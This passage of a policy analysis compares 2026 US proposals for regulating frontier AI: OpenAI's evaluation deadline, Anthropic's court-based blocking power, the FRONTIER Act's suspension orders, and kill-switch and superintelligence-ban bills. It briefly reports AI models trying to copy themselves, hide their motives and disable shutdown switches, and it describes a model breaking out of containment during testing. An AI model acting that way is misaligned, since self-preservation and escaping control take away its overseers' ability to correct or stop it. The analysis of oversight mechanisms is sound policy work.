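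OpenAI admits that policymakers "lack reliable ways to measure progress" towards recursive self-improvement. It wants CAISI to develop the methods urgently with developers, academics and national security agencies. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise but warns that whoever writes the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. A neutral law could end up relying on tests that the industry had shaped. She wants the methods to be published and independently validated, and CAISI to have final authorship.

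In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and then Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI published its models' progress on this measure, although it called the figures competitively sensitive.

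Perplexity is appealing as a common yardstick because it is a single number that tracks general ability. But Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek trade site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values also come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A model's skill at predicting text doesn't show whether it deceives its developer or whether its safeguards work. At best, a regulator could use perplexity to decide when to look more closely.

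Khan also objects that a developer would write its own transparency report and decide what to redact, with exceptions for security and trade secrets that are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She suggests that the developer file an unredacted copy with a regulator. The same worry applies to the evaluation findings, which the developer would also publish under OpenAI's proposal. Congress could fix this fairly easily by having CAISI publish its own summary.

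### The deadline clause in numbers

Khan's most serious objection is that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because the model comes out at the deadline even if CAISI is too busy to finish evaluating it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that developers make 30 covered releases a year, each evaluation occupies one team for six weeks, and CAISI has two teams. Working all 52 weeks, the two teams could finish about 17 evaluations. The other 13 models would be released unevaluated without any company breaking the law, even though evaluation is compulsory.

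| Teams (invented) | Weeks per evaluation (invented) | Evaluations possible in a year | Unevaluated, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| 2 | 6 | About 17 | About 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 26 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | About 34 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | About 34 | 0 |

Doubling the teams or halving the time closes the gap on average. But companies tend to respond to each other's launches with their own, so releases may cluster. If four teams received six models in the same week, with an eight-week deadline, they would finish four evaluations in week six and the other two in week twelve. Those two would miss the deadline even though CAISI had enough staff for the year as a whole.

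Congress could also shorten the queue by exempting more updates from re-evaluation. If half of the 30 releases were exempt, two teams could handle the remaining 15. This would be sensible if the thresholds reliably separated minor updates from dangerous ones, which again requires measurements that nobody has yet. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI could choose which models to test first. If it couldn't, the 13 that went untested might include the most dangerous model of the year.

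The clause also affects companies' incentives. A developer that can release on the deadline loses little if CAISI is short of staff, and has no particular reason to hurry when testers ask for better access. The phrase "other constraints" is loose enough that a company might try to benefit from a delay it caused. A statute could prevent this by starting the clock only when CAISI has everything it needs.

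If a model instead had to wait until CAISI finished evaluating it, two teams would still have the 13 leftover models in the queue at the end of the first year and would need about nine months to clear them. A model submitted then would wait that long before testing began. By the end of the second year, the wait would be nearly a year and a half. The staffing shortage would effectively cause a long pause in AI releases, without any finding that a model was dangerous. Developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a well-funded CAISI, but a government that disliked a company could punish it just by evaluating its models slowly.

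A hold would still not be a veto, because the developer could release the model once CAISI had finished, whatever it found. Congress could therefore reject the automatic release and keep the rest of OpenAI's scheme, including the developer's final say.

Khan suggests two remedies: funding that keeps pace with the number of evaluations, or a time-limited extension in place of the automatic green light. An extension works well when releases are bunched together. In the example with six models and four teams, six extra weeks would let CAISI finish all of them. An extension does little about a permanent shortage, because two teams will complete about 17 evaluations a year however long each model waits, so the funding is needed as well.

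OpenAI's published answer is that evaluation mustn't discourage frequent releases, and that companies may use outside testers before or alongside CAISI. Outside testing would give some protection if CAISI ran out of time, but the blueprint doesn't require it before release. Neither Lehane's September post nor OpenAI's statement of November 30 discusses the deadline again.

### Whether OpenAI accepts a government power to halt

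Lehane's September post is in some respects tougher than the June blueprint. In June, OpenAI wanted companies to report critical incidents "involving deployed models", a duty that might well not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. Lehane extends the duty to break-ins "during development or evaluation". He also wants the law to make developers monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that violate human intent or set boundaries, and demonstrate that their safeguards work.

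He wants governments to set the shared standards on when development should "slow or stop", but he doesn't propose that a government apply them to a particular company. He describes only OpenAI as stopping anything. It promises to slow or stop systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, as its safety policy requires. He refers Congress to the June blueprint for the content of a federal law, and under that blueprint CAISI can't block a release.

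The post describes an alignment-evaluation gate that OpenAI added to its own procedures before wider internal use of GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* instead lists compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among his demands. The article argues more plausibly that a well-resourced frontier developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the law would cost such a company little.

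Lehane leaves room for OpenAI to go further. He expects the company to support bills that "materially raise the safety bar", even if it would have designed them differently. These could include a bill with a power to halt models, though he doesn't name one. A week after his post, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterm elections. In November, the law firm Crowell & Moring found support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but said in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government made their scope and timing uncertain.

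OpenAI's language grew stronger over the autumn. On September 14, Altman wrote that the company now prepares "explicit safety cases", reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). He welcomed a federal framework with consistent requirements but didn't say that a federal official should be able to reject a safety case.

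In early November Lehane began speaking of "speed limits" for AI. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Limity dla sztucznej inteligencji. Nowy plan lidera*, summarising his interview with Axios, describes them as compulsory safeguards for the most powerful systems but doesn't say who would enforce them. On November 22 Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would be "committed to not crossing" until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better, and Altman endorsed the idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes the plan as an agreement among the companies themselves.

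Altman and Brockman went furthest on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. A developer that couldn't show this would have to stop. This reverses the burden of proof in the June blueprint, under which a developer may release a model even against CAISI's advice. But Altman and Brockman don't say who would judge the evidence or what would happen to a developer that carried on regardless, and they leave "society" to decide how far superintelligence should go.

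In these statements, OpenAI does not accept a government power to halt a model, but it rules one out only for CAISI. Compulsory limits would be hard to enforce without such a power. If Congress wrote OpenAI's thresholds into law and a company crossed one without adequate safeguards, somebody would have to order the company to stop. OpenAI has not said whether that should be an agency, a court or the other developers.

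## Anthropic's proposal: power to block through a court

Anthropic wants the government to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market, a power that OpenAI's blueprint would deny to CAISI. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, offers lawmakers several options for creating that power. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft keeps only one of those options, which requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge to stop the model.

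### What the June framework would require

The framework covers companies that develop models needing more than 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. A company must also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Because of the spending test, the framework would cover a laboratory that took in $50 million a year and spent $1.5 billion on research, which would be exempt from most of the duties in California, New York and Illinois.

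Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up or amplify the other three. They would publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and limits, with each model that is materially more capable or less well protected than their earlier ones. Every six months they would also publish a risk report covering all the models they offer and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. The report would have to estimate the danger that remains after safeguards. An outside reader should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with full access, which is a higher standard than the states set for the summaries they require.

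Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and access to the company's most capable models, and could question the company. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's risk estimate and whether the redactions were appropriate. The company could keep confidential information out of the review but generally couldn't suppress criticism.

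Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. The framework doesn't specify a percentage, but a 1% fine on a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $200 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million per violation in New York or Illinois. The framework is weaker than those states' laws on incident reporting, because it gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident instead of 72 hours.

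The framework also doesn't require the evaluator to finish examining a new model before its public release. The evaluator reviews the latest six-monthly report, so a model released a month after one report could be in use for five months before the next. Anthropic's plan would create a power to stop models, but a model might be released before anyone outside the company had examined it. Under OpenAI's plan, officials would examine every covered model before release but have no power to stop it.

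### Four violations that open the way to a block

Anthropic proposes that a government agency, which it doesn't name, could seek remedies when it finds one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
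4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories, even with safeguards in place.

Only the last of these requires a finding that a model is dangerous. The agency could also act against a company that kept its evaluator away from the model, without first proving what the evaluator would have found. This is sensible because otherwise a developer with something to hide would gain by obstructing the evaluation.

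The first remedy is a fine for releasing a model whose risks the company has not adequately reduced. The agency could also seek a ban on releasing further covered models until the company corrects the violation. Such a ban could be severe even if the current model stayed on sale, because frontier developers replace their models every few months. In extreme cases, the agency could seek to restrict a model already in use.

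The framework suggests three safeguards against misuse of these powers. One would require the agency to sue for each remedy instead of imposing it. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could issue a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it, or the courts could fast-track the case. Another safeguard would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The framework also calls for equal treatment of models with equal capabilities and quick judicial review for companies that object.

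The ban on using its own assessment would prevent the agency from seeking a block based on its scientists' findings. Suppose those scientists find that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, but the company and its evaluator both rate the risk as low. To seek a block, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access.

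Anthropic's proposal lets lawmakers choose which remedies and safeguards to combine. They can also begin with a "lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice later. A strong version would let the agency ban a model itself, with a court reviewing the ban afterwards, while a weak version would only let it sue for fines. Both fit the framework's stated aim to "block or deter" dangerous releases.

### The comparison with aviation

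Amodei argues for blocking power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the framework. He compares frontier models to cars, drugs and aircraft, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He uses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his template. He admits that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, so he would limit the blocking power to the four risks and protect it against political favouritism. He thinks stronger measures might be necessary if AI later came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft.

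Like aviation regulation, the framework requires testing and outside inspection and allows a product to be withdrawn from use, but it treats release differently. The FAA has approval power over new airliners, since it must certify an American manufacturer's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Anthropic's framework gives the government a form of suspension power instead, because a developer can release a model without anyone's consent unless a violation has already led to a ban.

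The FAA can also decide on its own that a type of aircraft is unsafe and ground it, and the manufacturer can challenge the order later. Anthropic's proposal includes an option that permits something similar for imminent catastrophes, but lawmakers who chose its stricter safeguards on the regulator's power would get a much weaker regulator. Aviation also has detailed engineering standards, many of them written after crashes. Anthropic's framework has only the phrase "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which should be defined before a catastrophe happens.

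### The October draft bill

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's report, the draft bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to reach the scale used in the state laws, which is more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

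Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the developers and their models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. A risk found on March 1 in an assessment completed on March 22 would therefore not have to be reported until March 25, unless the draft contains an earlier duty to warn.

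Commerce officials would then need an order from a judge of the federal district court in Washington to shut down the model, Business Today reported. The draft would forbid any other federal department, agency or officer from halting a model's development, release or internal use.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case about the danger, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

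Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, adds that Commerce would have to show why no alternative to a block would prevent the catastrophe. He also objects that, under the draft, the court must weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. A judge could hardly ignore the second harm, since Commerce has to prove the danger to win. But the one-sided instruction could still decide a close case against Commerce, especially if the developer's losses were certain and the catastrophe was only probable.

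### What narrowed between June and October

A company spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the June framework, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. This is fair for most of the duties on developers, who would still have to test their models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and report serious incidents. But the power to block a model is considerably narrower in the bill than in the framework.

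| | June framework | October draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a block | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Grounds | Any of the four violations | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
| Risks that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
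| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards and possibly licences | Registration, with evaluators certifying themselves |
| Halting internal use | Not stated clearly | A court could order it |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of who is covered, and possibly wider rulemaking | No power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

The most important change is to the grounds for blocking a model. Under the June framework, a developer could lose the right to release its next model for giving its evaluator too little access, but the October draft, as reported, would not allow a block for that reason alone. The draft also makes imminence a general condition. The June framework mentions imminent catastrophes only to explain when an agency might act before a court had ruled, so under it a significant but slower danger could still lead to an ordinary lawsuit.

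The damage and casualty figures changed little, if at all. In June Anthropic had already recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53, which uses the same figures as the October draft. But California uses them to decide which dangers a company must plan for and report on, while the draft uses them to decide when the government may stop a model, so they limit the government's power much more in the draft.

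The draft gives the agency no rulemaking power, which conflicts with a warning in Amodei's own essay. He writes that when Anthropic committed to fixed safety requirements, some turned out to matter little and the list left out important dangers. Legislation, he points out, is much harder to change than a company's policy. An agency that could update its standards would partly solve this, but under the draft Congress would have to pass another law to change them.

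The October draft is stronger in other respects. It lets a court halt a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, and it requires reports when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems. These changes address the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an evaluation rather than through a product on sale.

### Why a court might hold the veto

OpenAI's plan relies on publicity and liability, which may not deter a company in a close race and cannot undo a catastrophe. To prevent a catastrophe, someone outside the company needs the power to block a model before it causes harm.

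But the same power would let officials punish a company they disliked or extract favours from it. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. The president can dismiss a Commerce Secretary, whereas a federal judge has tenure for life, hears both sides and has to give reasons that a higher court can review.

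Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, would like a stronger bill but accepts part of this argument. In posts collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives that gives the executive branch more authority. He thinks even someone who took safety seriously might want to reduce an agency's rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers if they didn't trust the executive to use them responsibly, because a president could abuse those powers most easily.

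A court has weaknesses in this role. Judges have little experience of frontier models, and a judge who is not allowed to defer to anyone would alone have to settle disputes between experts. The company would usually know far more about its model than the officials trying to stop it. A hearing also takes time, although federal judges can issue temporary orders quickly in an emergency.

More importantly, the case for using a judge does not justify such a demanding trigger. A judge protects companies against a dishonest or vindictive official, and would do so equally well if the law allowed blocks when a model posed a significant risk or the company had obstructed an evaluation. Congress could also adopt the June option, a provisional order that lapses unless a court upholds it. This would let the government stop a model before a court rules, while leaving the final decision to a judge.

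### Is the trigger too high?

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or against harms such as AI-powered fraud. This is true of the blocking power, but other laws would still apply to the company. A bill about catastrophes has to leave out some serious harms, and giving one court the job of stopping every harmful model would probably be unwise.

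Even for catastrophes, the threshold can exclude dangerous models. Suppose one model is almost certain to help a criminal kill 40 people, while another has a 1% chance of helping one kill 10,000. The first falls below the casualty threshold, however strong the evidence. The second has an expected toll of 100 deaths, but a judge might well refuse to call a 1% chance an imminent risk. Evaluators are much more likely to find the second kind of danger, because their tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but seldom show when somebody will use it.

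thezvi argues in thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the Hugging Face breach would not have triggered anything under these thresholds, because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. He is too categorical. The draft asks about the risk of such harm, not whether it has already happened, and it has a separate duty to report breakouts. But he is probably right that a judge would not have blocked the model. Commerce would have had to argue that a much worse incident was about to follow, and after a breach with limited damage that would have been a hard case to win.

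Some critics think the draft would be worse than no new law. Calvin points to a provision that appears to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent a catastrophe. If that reading is correct, the bill would replace one route to an emergency order with a federal route that is very hard to use. Anthropic has since promised to revise the provision.

### Paid evaluators and a company writing its own rules

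The draft would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. An evaluator whose fee is guaranteed may still want the company to hire it again. Illinois permits the same arrangement for its compliance audits, but independence matters more under the draft because the evaluator may be the government's main source of information about a model it might need to stop.

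The lack of licensing for auditors makes this worse. Bullock expects that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He considers licensing the bare minimum for a credible system. Anthropic warned of this "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. It also suggested pooled funding, so that no evaluator would depend on a single developer. None of these protections appears in the accounts of the October draft.

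The third complaint is about who wrote the bill. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. When the framework came out in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that it went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, but predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to protect its dominance. By October the complaint had changed, and thezvi thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

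The changes since June give this suspicion some support, since most of those affecting the power to block make it harder for officials to stop a developer. But one change, the clause on internal use, would expose Anthropic's own research to a court order, and a company concerned only with its freedom to operate would have left it out. Lawmakers can also accept the useful provisions in an interested company's draft and rewrite the others. The danger is that they will treat the draft as the strongest law that is politically possible.

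Bullock judges the bill less harshly than most. He calls it "pretty reasonable" and says Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing one, which is more than other frontier labs have done. But he thinks it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways, and argues that a bill written after the summer's incidents should have gone further than one introduced in July. He says it improves on the FRONTIER Act by keeping auditors employed continuously and giving them better access to information, though he thinks the access provision needs more work because it may conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

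### Anthropic's reply and the November outline

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics over the following days. He said that policymakers had asked to see the June ideas as legislative text, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wants to become law. Some ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new to put into legal language. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on October 20 that the company would rewrite the draft's wording on state law, which Cimino called "not precise enough".

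He defended the role of the court but was less firm about the burden of proof. He wrote that a power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the damage and casualty thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them, and that Anthropic was still looking for ways to prevent evaluator shopping. He didn't propose a lower threshold or a licensing scheme.

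Cimino compared the court procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. thezvi thinks this comparison counts against the draft. Under American workplace safety law, the Labor Secretary can ask a court to stop an imminent danger and can get a temporary order before the employer is notified. A danger of death or serious physical harm to one worker can be enough, while the draft sets a minimum of 50 casualties. The law is therefore a good precedent for involving a judge but not for setting the threshold so high.

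Cimino added that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. This seems to conflict with the reported ban on suspension by any other federal agency. It also suggests that the bill might not protect Anthropic against another order like the one in June, which used export controls.

On November 5 the law firm Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). On November 30 Amodei published a broader outline for legislation, which is stronger than the October draft on several of the disputed points. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, and training as well as deployment could be blocked. A block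 could follow when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards, even long before a catastrophe was imminent.

Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some progressive members of Congress want to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei's outline does include a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a more capable new model to help build its successors. The wait would apply to every such model, without anyone having to prove to a judge that it was dangerous. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own models.

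## Proposals for an agency that can suspend a model itself

Anthropic's October draft would make officials win a court case before they could stop a model. Several members of Congress prefer to let an official order the company to stop and have a judge review the order afterwards. The most detailed bill of this kind is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. The European Union has been able to use a similar power since August 2.

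### What the FRONTIER Act asks of developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. The bill classifies a developer as "large" if it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

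The duties largely follow the Illinois act. Every frontier developer would have to produce release reports and report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and summaries of internal risk. However, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California largely lets companies decide what theirs contain. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a company that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

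A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, read the reports and license outside assessors. The bill mentions the appointment only in its definitions and provides no office, staff or general budget. The fees it authorises cover only the cost of keeping a register of developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also points out that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

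### Licensed assessors

The government would get most of its technical knowledge from private assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. Each very large developer would have to retain a licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, both for models it used internally and for models it released. The assessor would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't edit the report first. The company would then have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the assessor would have another seven days to say whether that was enough.

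To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to be badly protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The risk of losing their licence gives assessors a reason to be strict, even though they tend to go easier on clients who pay them. But the bill would protect them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

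Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* welcomes this division of labour because the specialists do the testing and Commerce intervenes only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the licensed-assessor model and so has a stake in its adoption, also supports the bill, but it wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards much earlier.

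The assessors would apply an odd standard, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. An assessor would therefore have to forecast how much good a commercial product will do. A company that expected its model to cure diseases could justify more risk than one whose model wrote advertisements.

The bill doesn't require a new model to be assessed before release. The duty to hire an assessor would start at least a year after the under secretary licensed the first assessor able to take on a client. The power to suspend models has no such delay, so the Secretary of Commerce could use it before any licensed assessor had examined a model.

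### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is ambiguous because the bill treats a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Such a chance can be present today even if the harm is years away, whereas "imminent" usually means that the harm is about to happen.

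Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping a criminal kill 10,000 people. If a court accepted 1% as a material risk and followed the definition literally, the Secretary could suspend the model immediately, and the word "imminent" would add almost nothing. If the court gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning, the Secretary might have to show that the criminal was about to act, which would make the bill almost useless in this case. Congress could remove the doubt by specifying whether the risk or the harm must be imminent.

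*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, assumes something closer to the narrow reading. It argues that a developer would have to report stolen weights, a loss of control or certain kinds of deception even if nobody had been hurt. The essay takes this to include a model that breaks out of its testing environment, as happened before the Hugging Face breach. But it argues that the Secretary could not respond to such a report with an order unless the risk reached 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

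### How a suspension would work

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger left no time. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. For an order served on March 1, the latest dates would be:

| Date | What happens |
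|---|---|
| March 11 | The company's last day to ask for a hearing |
| April 10 | The Secretary must decide the case, if the company asked on March 11 |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. But an officer chosen by the Secretary could conduct the hearing, and the Secretary would decide the outcome. A final order would need a written finding that the risk exists, and so would each renewal. Each renewal could last up to 90 days, with no limit on the number of renewals. The company could apply for release at any point, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

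Until there was a final order, a company could challenge a provisional one in court only by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. After a final order, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. The judge could overturn the order for being arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Such a case is much harder for a company to win than one under Anthropic's draft, where the judge decides everything afresh.

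An order could take a whole model offline, or it could just exclude certain customers or uses, or require a particular safeguard. It could also stop internal use and further development. It would normally extend to modified versions and to new models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. The fine for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

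The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause is meant to prevent a repeat of June's export-control order against Anthropic. It would work only if officials gave their real reasons, because an order citing a different danger would fall outside the clause.

### Developers' positions and the November revision

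The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal regulation of the industry so far, but predicted that it would not entirely satisfy either safety advocates or the big companies. OpenAI and Anthropic support most of the duties the bill would impose, but their own proposals show that they would probably want to amend its provision on suspension. OpenAI would deny CAISI the power to suspend a model, and Anthropic would leave that power to a judge.

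Industry's main gain from the original bill was preemption, which would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on November 19 Trahan outlined a revision that would let state laws survive if they are more protective. Under that revision, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national standard, would lose much of what it could have gained from the bill. Trahan's office hadn't listed the group among the bill's supporters in July.

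The revision would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The power to order corrections is close to what Fathom asked for. If an assessor found that a model's filters didn't work, officials could order a repair without having to predict a catastrophe. How strong this power is will depend on the wording, and at the end of November Trahan had published only a summary.

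### Bills that go further or take another route

Licensing would require government approval for new models. The idea has returned to Congress in several forms since Altman and Microsoft proposed it in 2023. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act framework would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Companies worth $1 billion or more would also need approval from Congress itself, which seems likely to make a technical decision political.

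Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, would operate the testing program. A developer that refused to take part could not release its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A developer that took part would not have to achieve a good result to release its system. The department would later recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress.

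The AI Kill Switch Act deals with what happens after release. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

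The kill-switch bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran probably doesn't address the Hugging Face breach, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says it does. A covered incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties, whereas the breach began during a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. The FRONTIER Act would suit this case better because its definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control over a model that the developer uses only internally.

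A duty to keep an off switch is sensible, but the switch may fail when it matters most. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable such switches. The duty would still help with ordinary failures, and would at least make a company practise a shutdown before it needed one. If Congress wanted both bills, it would have to reconcile them, because the FRONTIER Act allows no other route to an order against imminent catastrophic risks unless the other law expressly refers to the Act's procedure.

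### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would pause the training and modification of systems above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system, and the department could order a dangerous system disconnected or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

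Sanders and Casar's proposal would permanently ban superintelligence itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, defines it as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of this definition may be too broad, because current models already match people at many tasks. A ban meant for future systems could therefore cover products already on sale, unless the final text specified how many tasks, which ones, and which people a model must match.

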